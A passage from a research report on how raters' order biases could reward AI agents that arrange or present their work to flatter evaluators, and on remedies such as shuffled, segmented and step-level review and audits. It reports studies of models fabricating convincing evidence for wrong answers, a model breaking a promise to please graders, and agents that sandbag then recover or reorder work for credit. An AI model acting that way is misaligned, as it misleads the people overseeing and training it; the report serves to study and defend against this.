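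This is a contrast effect in the kind of feedback that can train an agent, but no agent learned from it here. It may also be sensible teaching, since good trainers encourage progress.

Whether an agent could benefit from a deliberate lapse depends on how people balance praise and criticism. If their feedback equals the change in quality, it cancels out like the bonus in the robot study. An agent whose quality goes from 3 down to 1 and back to 3 receives −2 and then +2, so it gains nothing. But if people criticise a lapse half as strongly as they praise a recovery, the same sequence gives −1 and then +2, and the agent can repeat it for a net gain of 1 each time. A deliberately clumsy first draft would then benefit the agent even if the rater scored every draft separately. The dog experiment does not show which of these patterns people follow over time.

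### Answers that convince without being correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training language models on human judgment can go wrong. The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

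None of the training used live human ratings. For the questions, one reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another from general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. With the general reward model, accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The last two columns show how often evaluators approved incorrect outputs.

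| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its mistake was easy to spot.

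Other researchers later examined the code and found that, in the question task, the reward models never saw the story. The language model saw only its beginning, which in about 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct. When the researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories, a newer language model and better prompts, accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

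They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the models for the other two rows of the table. In the programming task, the model's limits cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which might also explain part of that result. The original team replied that they had withheld the information deliberately, to simulate evaluators who have no time to read a long text. Some raters of long agent episodes are surely in that position. Even so, the size of the effects in the table is weak evidence about ordinary training, in which developers try to give the reward model what it needs to judge an answer.

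The corrected run suggests that training can produce real improvement when the reward reflects it. This is less reassuring about agents that exploit order than about models that invent evidence. A model that finds the right answer has no need to fabricate support for a wrong one, but an agent that does better work can still gain by presenting it in a flattering order. The two compete only if arranging the work takes effort away from doing it.

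Wen and colleagues did not test for order effects. An easy first step would be to compare where the first serious mistake appears in the arguments written before and after training. If mistakes had moved to places where evaluators tend to miss them, that would be a small version of the effect this report describes.

### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how reward-seeking develops during training. This is difficult because a model that aims for its grader's approval behaves identically to one that aims for what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

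To test whether a model cares more about graders than about users or developers, researchers trained two copies of it on invented news articles, papers and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style and that users or developers prefer another. The second copy read the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style its graders supposedly reward, the model cares more about graders. Stating the preferences in a prompt would work less well, because a capable model might suspect a test.

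They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. The results changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, so training had not just made the model more obedient to everyone.

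The clearest results concern honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that a late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had read that graders reward finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had read that they reward honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a hand-picked example, a late version answered 4 when a user asked for an odd number but a stray note mentioned a grader that rewards even ones.

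In this study, Højmark and colleagues used automated graders and planted the beliefs about them. They did not test any belief about order. But the training data of large language models probably covers the peak–end rule and other human biases, so a model being trained to please human raters could predict fairly well which endings they like before it receives any ratings.

The method could be used to test whether a model exploits order. One copy of the model would read that raters judge an episode mainly by how it ends, and another would read that they judge it mainly by how it begins. Both would then get the same six unrelated tasks to do in any order. If the first copy saved its best work for the end and the second started with it, their beliefs about the raters would explain the difference. That result would show that a model exploits order when it has such beliefs, but not whether ordinary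 training on ratings makes it do so.

### Other reasons for a strong finish

If a trained agent saves its best work for last, a researcher has to rule out causes unrelated to the raters before concluding that the agent learned this from their bias.

Many training methods use *discounting*, which counts a reward slightly less for each step of delay. Discounting is a common explanation for odd timing in an agent's behaviour, but it favours doing valuable work early. In the table-clearing task, each step multiplies the reward by 0.99, so if nobody ever stepped in, taking the glass first would score 7.89 in total and taking it last would score 7.79. This explains why the robot without a model of trust went for the glass first. It also makes the trust-aware robot's order more telling, because that robot delayed its most valuable task despite the discount.

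With penalties, discounting instead gives an agent a small reason to put off a failure it can't avoid, because a loss of 9 points counts as only 8.65 if it comes at the fifth step rather than the first. A pattern of strong starts and late failures could therefore come from the discount alone, even though it would look like an attempt to exploit raters' primacy bias.

The task itself can also produce a strong finish. A coding agent learns how a project works while fixing the first few bugs, so its later fixes may be better. It may also leave the hardest bug until last because the easier ones help to explain it, which would make the ending understate the agent's skill. Comparing the agent with one trained on the same tasks, but rewarded by hidden tests instead of ratings, would help separate these effects from those of training on ratings. Both agents would learn about the project as they worked,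 but only the one trained on ratings could have learned the raters' preferences.

Some learning algorithms have a bias that resembles part of the peak–end rule. Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*. They had a small neural network estimate the value of two ten-step paths. The steady path gave 2 points at every step. The uneven path gave 10 points at the third step, 6 at the last, and none at the others. After discounting, the steady path was worth about 16.1 points and the uneven one 12.8, but under some settings the network estimated a higher value for the uneven path.

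The mistaken preference comes from how the algorithm passes credit back to earlier steps. It uses an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent states that determines how much credit each gets for a new reward. A sudden large reward causes a large correction, which the trace spreads over earlier states. Because the network uses the same weights for all its estimates, one large correction can distort many of them. The preference appeared when the trace faded fairly quickly but not immediately. It disappeared when Veselý and colleagues used an *adaptive optimiser*, which scales down unusually large corrections.

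This bias could make an agent prefer an episode with one spectacular success to a better episode without one, even if every rater weighted all moments equally. It is a poor explanation for strong endings, though, because the peak in the experiment came at the third step of ten, and Veselý and colleagues did not report results for other positions. They conclude that adaptive optimisers are necessary for rational estimates in similar networks, but one toy problem and a network with 16 hidden units are weak evidence for such a general claim.

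The bias is also unlikely to explain much about current language-model agents if their training resembles that in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026). That training used an adaptive optimiser without eligibility traces and gave every part of an output equal credit.

### Measuring quality position by position

Giving every segment of an episode the same credit also encourages padding, since the others can be filler if one good segment earns the reward for the whole episode. Labiad and colleagues checked for this in a system that learns to give hints for hard mathematics problems.

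A small model writes a list of up to ten hints. A larger model, which does not change during training, then makes 128 attempts at the problem, divided almost equally among the hints. In the version checked, the reward for the list is the success rate of its best hint. A list with one useful hint and nine useless ones can therefore earn as much as a list of ten useful ones, so the small model could have learned to write one good hint and fill the rest of the list with anything.

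On 1,000 hard problems not used in training, the larger model's success rate was lowest with the first hint in the list, at 1.3%, and highest with the fifth, at 2.7%. The other rates were all close to 2%, and the differences among positions two to ten were within the margin of error. Each position had a hint in at least 89% of the lists, so the later figures did not come from a few unusually long lists. In a separate test, using all ten hints solved 39.8% of the problems, while spending the same number of attempts on a single randomly chosen hint solved 22.7%, so the later hints were useful.

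Labiad and colleagues scored each hint separately, with an evaluator that never saw the rest of the list, so a hint's position could not affect its score. Shuffling the hints leaves the success rate of the best one unchanged. The method is more useful than the result, which is not evidence against the exploitation of order because order could not influence the reward.

The same check would work on a coding agent that has to fix six unrelated bugs and can choose the order. Hidden tests would measure how often the fix in each position works, before and after training on people's ratings of whole episodes. The invented result below uses the weights from the earlier example, where the rater counts the last segment three times as much as the first.

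| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average | Weighted by the rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working fixes before training | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Working fixes after training | 50% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 60% | 63.75% |

The agent fixes as many bugs as before, but its rating goes up. An average over all six positions would show no change, so a developer would need the figure for each position.

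A row like this could mean that the agent moved the easy bugs to the end, or that it became more careful towards the end and more careless at the start. Recording how often the untrained agent fixes each bug would show which happened, because it measures difficulty in a way that training cannot change. If the bugs in the last positions are easier than those in the first, the agent has reordered its work, and if they are equally hard, it has shifted its effort.

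## Evidence on segmented, randomised and independent review

A developer who suspects that raters favour certain orders can change what the raters see, which questions they answer, or how training turns their answers into a reward. Few researchers have tested whether these changes reduce order effects in ratings of agents, so the arguments for most of the changes rely on arithmetic and on experiments done for other purposes.

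### Showing segments in random order

If software shuffles an episode's segments before a rater sees them, the agent cannot choose which one comes last. Suppose the rater gives position $j$ a weight $w_j$, and the weights of all $n$ positions add up to 1. A shuffled segment is equally likely to land in any position, so its expected weight is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j = \frac{1}{n}$$

Shuffling the segments makes each one count the same on average, so the expected rating equals the unweighted average of their quality. In the earlier example, where the last of six segments counted three times as much as the first, a weaker agent that ended with its best work scored 1.3 points higher than a stronger agent that began with its best work. With shuffling, the stronger agent's expected rating is 4.0 and the weaker agent's is 3.7, whatever order they worked in.

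Shuffling turns the bias into noise, which more data can average out. The stronger agent's rating in one random order has a standard deviation of 0.45, which is more than the gap between the two agents. If four raters each see a different shuffle, the standard deviation of their average falls to 0.23. Without shuffling, more data would only have made the bias clearer.

Shuffling also removes some contrast effects. In the acclimation model, some position weights are negative, which gives an agent a reason to include poor work. But for eight segments at the rates used earlier, the weights average about 0.07, so under shuffling better work always raises the expected rating. The signal is very weak. With segments of quality 1 to 8, shuffling alone gives the rating a standard deviation of 2.6 points, while improving one segment by a full point raises the expected rating by only 0.07.

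Raters whose scores are not weighted sums can still reward the wrong work. For example, a rater might add up the quality of the segments, then add half of each increase in quality from one segment to the next.

| Segments as shown | True total | Bonus for jumps | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 5 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| 5, 1, 5 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| 5, 5, 1 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Over all orders, the uneven episode averages 12.33 and beats the steady one, although its true total is lower. In general, a rater who adds a fraction $c$ of each upward jump gives a shuffled episode an expected bonus of

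$$\frac{c}{n}\sum_{i<j}\left|q_i - q_j\right|$$

where $q_i$ is the quality of segment $i$. The bonus depends on how much the segments differ and not at all on the agent's order. An agent trained on these ratings would gain nothing by arranging its work but could gain by neglecting part of it. If the rater also subtracted the same fraction of every drop, rises and drops would cancel on average, so the problem comes from raters who notice improvement more than decline.

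A rater who follows the peak–end rule also favours the uneven episode, even when the segments are shuffled. Suppose the score is the average of the best segment and the last one. After shuffling, the uneven episode's last segment averages 3.67, but its best is worth 5 wherever it falls. The uneven episode therefore scores 4.33 on average, and the steady one scores 4.

The gain from shuffling also depends on the order in which the reward model receives the segments during training. If it receives them in the agent's original order, with a rating from a shuffled viewing, that order is unrelated to the rating and there is no order effect to learn. If it receives them in the order the rater saw, it can learn the position weights very accurately, because shuffling has separated position from content. It would then apply those weights to new episodes in the order the agent chose, which would restore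 the agent's incentive to exploit order. To prevent this, the developer would have to shuffle the segments again whenever the reward model scores an episode.

Many trajectories make no sense when shuffled. For example, a reviewer who sees a repair before the fault cannot judge either one. Developers could keep dependent steps together in blocks and shuffle only the blocks, but the agent would still control the order within each block. Shuffling also removes the reward for good ordering, since an agent that tests before deploying would score the same as one that tests afterwards. Shuffling suits lists of unrelated jobs much better than single long projects.

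The most direct evidence comes from AI judges. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) studied seven models that decide whether an agent may carry out a proposed action. When the same evidence was presented in a different order, six of the seven models changed their decision on 17% to 91% of 98 proposals. Bounite and Iklassov then presented the evidence in three orders that the requester could not choose, and accepted a decision only if all three agreed. Depending on the judge, contradictory decisions fell from 3–47% of proposals to 0–2%. This method required three calls to the judge instead of one, and it produced no decision on 5% to 65% of proposals.

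*Rehearse* (2026) applies a similar rule to pairs of options, counting a verdict only if the judge gives the same one in both orders. This reduced the spread between repeated runs from 5.1 to 1.7 points, but it discards the cases where order matters instead of averaging over them. In ratings of agents, these would probably be episodes of mixed quality, because reordering uniformly good or bad work changes little. A developer who dropped them would lose much of the feedback on the episodes where an agent had the most to gain from how it ordered its work.

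Researchers more often randomise the order of whole outputs when the raters are human. In *PsychoAgent* (2026), five people each scored 27 outputs from AI systems in a separately randomised order, without knowing which system produced which output. Randomising the order stops one system from always following a weak rival, but does not change the order within each output.

Raters might also be less sensitive to order when segments seem unrelated. *Recency effect disappears when information is integrated from independent perceptual sources* (2025) reports a perception study with four participants, whose accuracy depended on the order of two brief signals when both came from the same source, but not when they came from different sources. Presenting an agent's fixes as separate jobs might therefore weaken order effects even without shuffling, although judging brief signals is very different from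 reviewing code.

### Short clips and sampled segments

A rater who sees only one short clip usually can't tell whether it came from the start or end of an episode, so the clip's position can hardly affect its score. Christiano and colleagues used short clips to save raters' time, not to prevent order effects. They found longer clips more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, raters spent much of their time working out what was happening. Above a certain length, rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

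Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work in which people judged whole trajectories, with less than ten times the human effort. Segmented review can evidently take little effort per comparison when a clip makes sense by itself. It was less successful in the video game Qbert, where an agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. The researchers suggest that short clips of this game may be confusing and hard to evaluate. The clips in the study also usually started from different situations, which makes comparisons harder to interpret because a player can look skilful in a clip that begins just after a lucky break.

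Some failures cannot be seen in a clip of any reasonable length. In the table-tennis game Pong, one version of the training produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies could go on indefinitely. This happened because all the simulated feedback came from the start of training, not because the clips were short, but a two-second clip of such a rally would still look like competent play.

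Choosing which segments to show creates its own bias. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, keep an agent's 50 most recent trajectories and sample from those with high and lower predicted scores. From each selected trajectory, they take a fixed-length segment, chosen at random half the time and otherwise the one with the highest predicted score.

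This sampling rule would be risky if the segment's rating counted for the whole episode. An episode with segments worth 1, 1, 4, 4, 7 and 7 has an average quality of 4, but the segments shown from it would average 5.5 if the predictions were right. The rule would therefore reward a high peak even if every rater were unbiased. Kharyal and colleagues avoid this by using each rating only to score the segment that received it.

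The results don't show whether the sampling reduces order effects. In two of three simulated tasks, the method did about as well without the sampling rule and a second refinement. The simulated ratings came from the task's true reward, so they contained no order effects. Eight people rated segments and reported a low workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but these segments came from a fixed collection.

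### Scoring every step

Raters can also judge every step of an episode instead of a sample. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 trajectories in which AI agents used software tools. The experts rated each step good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1). Two experts labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps, so people can do this fairly consistently, at least with training and written rules.

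An agent can take mostly correct steps and still fail. In one of the four sets of tasks, 64.3% of the steps in failed trajectories were correct. The smallest model had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks and so had less time to make mistakes. An agent trained only on its average step score could also learn to give up early.

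A reviewer who judges steps separately can also miss harm. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a temporary folder as a backup, and an hour later makes the folder public to share a log file. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but together they leak the list.

Fan and colleagues partly deal with this through a rule that counts every step depending on an earlier mistake as bad until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. To test the rule, they had AI models score the steps of eight attempts at each of a set of research questions, and used the scores to help choose one attempt. Without the rule, the chosen answers were right less often for two of the three models, falling from 64.2% to 50.9% for one of them, but more often for the third. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so dropping the rule meant seven fewer right answers for that model, three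 fewer for another and two more for the third. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that judging steps without their history leads to worse choices.

The same test supports checking the outcome separately. For all five models tested, first picking out the attempts that seemed to have succeeded and then using step scores to choose among them gave better results than the outcome judgment alone. In a review of an agent, one rater could examine only the finished product while others scored the steps. The order of the work could then affect the first rater's judgment only through the product itself.

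Scoring each step does not stop an agent from deliberately lowering its quality to get credit for recovering. In the earlier example, people criticise a lapse half as strongly as they praise the recovery, so the lapse earns −1 and the recovery +2. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes credit for later rewards back to earlier actions, which gives the lapse a net credit of +1. *MONA* (2025) proposes training each step using only its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how much it improves later prospects. The lapse would then keep its −1, and the agent would have no reason to repeat it.

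This method blocks multi-step set-ups, whichever rater bias they exploit. It does not prevent an agent from exploiting a rater within a single step, which *MONA* describes as an easier problem. The agent also loses the incentive to follow any plan whose value the overseer cannot recognise at the time.

### One rater throughout or a new one for each segment

If one person scores every segment of an episode, the ratings are not independent, because that person can compare each segment with the last one or stick to an earlier verdict. In the court-case experiment, rating piece by piece even produced a recency effect. If a different person scores each segment and sees only that one, they have no previous segment to compare it with and no earlier verdict to defend. Moving a segment within the episode can then change its rating only if the move changes the segment itself.

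The main problem is that some raters are stricter than others. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed 2,611 reviews of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Two reviewers who scored the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall index, although both used a detailed checklist. The stricter one joined in May and scored about half of each later batch, which lowered the raw average by about 0.4 standard deviations. The raw scores therefore seemed to level off, but after adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August.

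A staffing rota could also create an order effect, without any psychological bias. If stricter reviewers usually worked in the afternoon and scored the later segments, an agent would benefit from doing its best work in the earlier ones. Randomly assigning reviewers to segments prevents this and lets differences in strictness partly cancel out. If six randomly chosen reviewers score one segment each, the standard deviation that strictness adds to the episode's average score is about 41% of what it would be if one of them scored every segment.

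A developer can adjust for reviewers' strictness only if several reviewers have scored some of the same segments. Zhang and Esposito could separate the reviewers' effect on scores from the agent's because one reviewer had scored every batch and another had also scored many of them. Their method assumes that harder interviews do not go to particular reviewers and that each reviewer's strictness stays constant. They also warn that strictness varies with the type of failure, so a single correction for each reviewer is not enough.

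Using a new reviewer for each segment takes more time because each one has to learn the context. If understanding a project takes ten minutes and judging a segment takes five, one reviewer needs 40 minutes for six segments, while six reviewers need 90 minutes in total. A written summary of the earlier work would save time but could bring back first-impression and contrast effects. If the agent wrote the summary, it could also choose the order in which reviewers learn about its earlier work.

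### Averaging interval ratings

A cheaper option is to keep one rater, ask for a score after every segment, and combine the scores with a formula, so the rater doesn't have to sum up the episode from memory. This worked in the flat-pack robot experiment, where the average of the interval ratings stayed stable while the recalled ratings did not.

An average also limits the effect of contrast. Suppose the rater adds a fraction $c$ of the change in quality since the previous segment to each score. The changes in the middle cancel, and the average becomes

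$$\bar q + \frac{c\,(q_n - q_1)}{n}$$

where $\bar q$ is the average quality. With $c = 0.5$ and six segments that run from 1 to 7, rising order scores one point more than falling order. With 60 segments over the same range, the gap is only 0.1. As with shuffling, the cancellation fails if the rater reacts more strongly to rises than to drops.

The formula's accuracy depends on where the boundaries between segments fall. Suppose half of an agent's work deserves a 7 and the other half a 1. The agent scores 4 if each half is one segment, but 5.8 if it can divide the good half into four segments and leave the bad half whole. The developer should therefore set the boundaries, for example by time or by task, or weight each segment by how much work it contains.

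Luebbers and colleagues warn that frequent questions can bore or tire participants. They also suggest leaving more time between major events, which makes a study longer. If a failure comes at the end, they advise experimenters to continue the interaction so that the failure doesn't dominate people's memories. This advice would be harmful in training, because an agent could do the same by adding a few easy tasks after a mistake.

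They propose that robots use order effects deliberately. A robot's planning software could penalise a likely failure more heavily near the start or end of an interaction, and could prolong the interaction if a failure occurred. They also suggest reversing the technique to make a robot's failures more prominent when people trust it too much. A planner that used order effects to improve people's impressions would be a hand-written version of the behaviour an agent might learn from holistic ratings.

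### Written criteria before an overall verdict

With written criteria, raters know what to count before they see the work. A reviewer might record whether the tests pass, how many requested changes are missing and whether the final report mentions every known fault. A formula would then combine the answers. This should weaken order effects that come from weighing good and bad moments against each other. It would help less when a first impression changes how the reviewer interprets the evidence for each criterion.

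The evidence is indirect. In the elite gymnastics finals, performing later raised women's execution scores but not their difficulty scores, as one would expect if order has less effect on criteria that can be checked. But in the ultimate Frisbee experiment, viewers who left the specific ratings until the end still showed primacy, so a checklist filled in at the end may come too late to prevent it.

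A checklist also doesn't guarantee that raters agree or use the full scale. Zhang and Esposito's reviewers differed in strictness even though they scored nine categories, each with several items. The raters in *PsychoAgent* used five written criteria, and most of their scores fell between 4 and 5 out of 5. The researchers adjusted for each rater's average and spread on each criterion before comparing systems. Criteria that point to something a reviewer can check, such as a test result, are probably safer than broad ones such as "carefulness".

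The order of the questions also matters, because a reviewer who gives the overall verdict first may fill in the criteria to match it. Asking for the criteria first avoids this, but an overall verdict given afterwards can still be biased, so the safest training signal is the formula's result. However, a formula leaves out anything its designer forgot to list. A separate box for serious problems would help, as long as a reviewer can use it to stop an episode from earning a reward, not just to take off a point.

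### Withholding earlier verdicts

Commitment effects require a rater to know an earlier verdict, so a developer can prevent some of them by hiding that verdict. For example, one person can approve an agent's plan and another can rate the result without being told about the approval. Unlike the supervisors who gave higher ratings to employees they had helped to choose, the second reviewer would have no earlier choice to defend, but they might not know why the plan made sense.

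Delaying the request for a verdict may also help. In the Polish criminal cases, order affected people's final ratings about twice as much when they had also given an interim verdict. This does not necessarily count against interval ratings, because the interim verdict was about the whole case. An interval rating can cover only the latest segment, so the rater never has to commit to a view of the whole episode.

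AI judges can be very sensitive to an earlier label. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) tested models that identify a speaker's emotion from speech. In one set of results, the researchers inserted a supposed earlier answer into the model's instructions. Accuracy was about 50% when that answer was "neutral" or "happy", but between 18% and 23% when it was "sad", "angry", "disgust" or "fearful". When the researchers knew how a model responded without an earlier label, they could correct for each label's effect and recover 56% of the lost accuracy. Leaving the label out would avoid the loss entirely, so they offer the correction for systems where that is impossible.

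In the same study, one model's accuracy rose when it saw earlier labels, although about 44% of its answers changed. A developer who checked only an AI judge's average accuracy could miss how much its earlier verdicts influenced its later ones.

Hiding earlier judgments sometimes hides useful information. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) observes that a person who commits to a private judgment first can contribute independent evidence, but that early advice can supply knowledge the person lacks. It recommends recording both the first judgment and when the person saw other people's views. A reviewer could therefore score an agent's work alone, read the other reviews and then revise the score. Using the first score for training would prevent the other reviews from biasing the training signal, and the revised score could still be used to catch mistakes.

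### Estimating the bias and removing it

A developer could try to remove the bias from the ratings afterwards instead of changing the review. The idea is older than modern reward models. Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010), in *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, start from the finding that people cannot rate on an absolute scale and rely on reference points from recent experience. If the influence of recent experience is regular enough to model, software can try to remove it.

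The correction for position weights described earlier assumes that developers know the weights. If a reward model has to estimate both the weights and the quality of each segment, shuffling one episode does not provide enough information. For example, if raters give a two-segment episode 4.6 in one order and 3.4 in the other, different combinations of weights and segment qualities could produce those scores.

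| Possible explanation | Quality of A and B | Weight of first and last place | Rating of A, B | Rating of B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bias, very uneven work | 1 and 7 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Large bias, fairly even work | 3 and 5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

Both explanations fit the ratings exactly, so more ratings of these two orders would not help tell them apart. The average of the two ratings is 4.0 under either explanation, so the developer can recover the quality of the whole episode but not that of each segment. Rating each segment alone, or together with segments from other episodes, would distinguish the explanations if the rater used a weighted sum.

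Even then, ratings alone can't establish that the extra weight is a mistake, because raters can have good reason to care how the work ends. Removing a justified weight would damage the training signal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues more generally that the same behaviour can result from many combinations of preferences and biases, and that choosing between them requires information the behaviour does not contain. Asking raters which of their judgments were biased does not fully solve the problem, because even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

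An outside measure of true quality can settle many of these cases. A developer could choose a few hundred episodes with hidden test suites, estimate how ratings differ from the test results at each position, and apply that correction to other episodes. The correction could fail if the other episodes involved a different kind of work, since the direction of order effects varies between tasks. A partial correction also leaves part of the incentive. If it removed 80% of the bias in the earlier example, reversing the order from falling to rising would gain 0.36 points instead of 1.8, and training could still find that gain.

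Dropping unreliable raters is not enough either, because someone who always gives too much weight to endings looks consistent until they see the same work in another order. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should separate real preferences from variation caused by things a reward model should not learn, including the order of presentation. In their analysis of existing ratings, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's view of whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but this result concerns inconsistency in general.

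### An audit for order effects

Developers could measure how much order affects their raters before choosing a remedy. An audit would need episodes with separable segments, such as six unrelated bug fixes, and a hidden test suite to measure the quality of each. Different people would see the same segments in different orders, because someone who had already seen the fixes would remember them. The best work would come at the start for some raters, in the middle for others and at the end for the rest.

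*AgentLens* (2026) compares pairs of coding agents' trajectories in both orders and records the advantage of whichever agent comes second. Half the difference between the two results estimates how much better one agent is, and half their sum estimates the advantage of coming second. The effect of order was small in two such checks. These checks varied the order of the candidates, but a similar calculation works within an episode. If the six segments score 4.9 in rising order and 3.1 in falling order, half the sum gives a quality of 4.0, and half the difference gives an order effect of 0.9.

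Some raters should see the same order as others, so that the audit can measure how much ratings differ for ordinary reasons. Bounite and Iklassov call this baseline the *floor*, and count a change in order as having an effect only if it changes more decisions than repeating the test unchanged does. In their tests of AI agents, an irrelevant technical setting changed the order of the agent's tools and altered up to 17% of individual results, but the overall success rate of attacks on the agent moved by at most five percentage points because many of the changes cancelled out. Averages can hide such changes, so an audit of raters should report how many verdicts change as well as how far the average moves.

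Detecting small order effects takes many ratings. If ratings of the same episode have a standard deviation of 2 points, an audit needs about 250 ratings for each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gap. The ratings could come from several episodes, which would also show whether the effect depends on the task.

To see whether agents exploit the effect, the developer would save copies of the policy during training and give each copy the same jobs to do in whatever order it chooses. Using the position weights from the audit of the raters and the qualities from the hidden tests, the developer can calculate how far the weighted rating exceeds the plain average of quality. This difference measures how well the agent's order suits its raters. For the six segments above, it is 0.9 in rising order, −0.9 in falling order and zero on average over random orders. A steady rise during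 training would mean that the agent was moving towards the order its raters favoured. The rise would be convincing only if it were larger than the differences between training runs that vary only in their random starting point.

The raters can also change during training. Zhang and Esposito estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that an evaluation of their interviewing agent became too old to be useful after about five weeks, and their reviewers also changed during the study. Mixing some old episodes into each new batch without telling the raters would show whether their weights had shifted.

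The number could still rise simply because an agent gets better at a project as it goes along. Reversing the order in which raters see the work would test this. One policy would train on ratings from people who saw its unrelated jobs in the order it did them, and a second on ratings from people who saw them in reverse. Raters who favour strong endings would teach the first policy to save its best work for last and the second to start with it. Learning on the job would improve later work under both policies, so if the policies diverged, the cause would be the viewing order.
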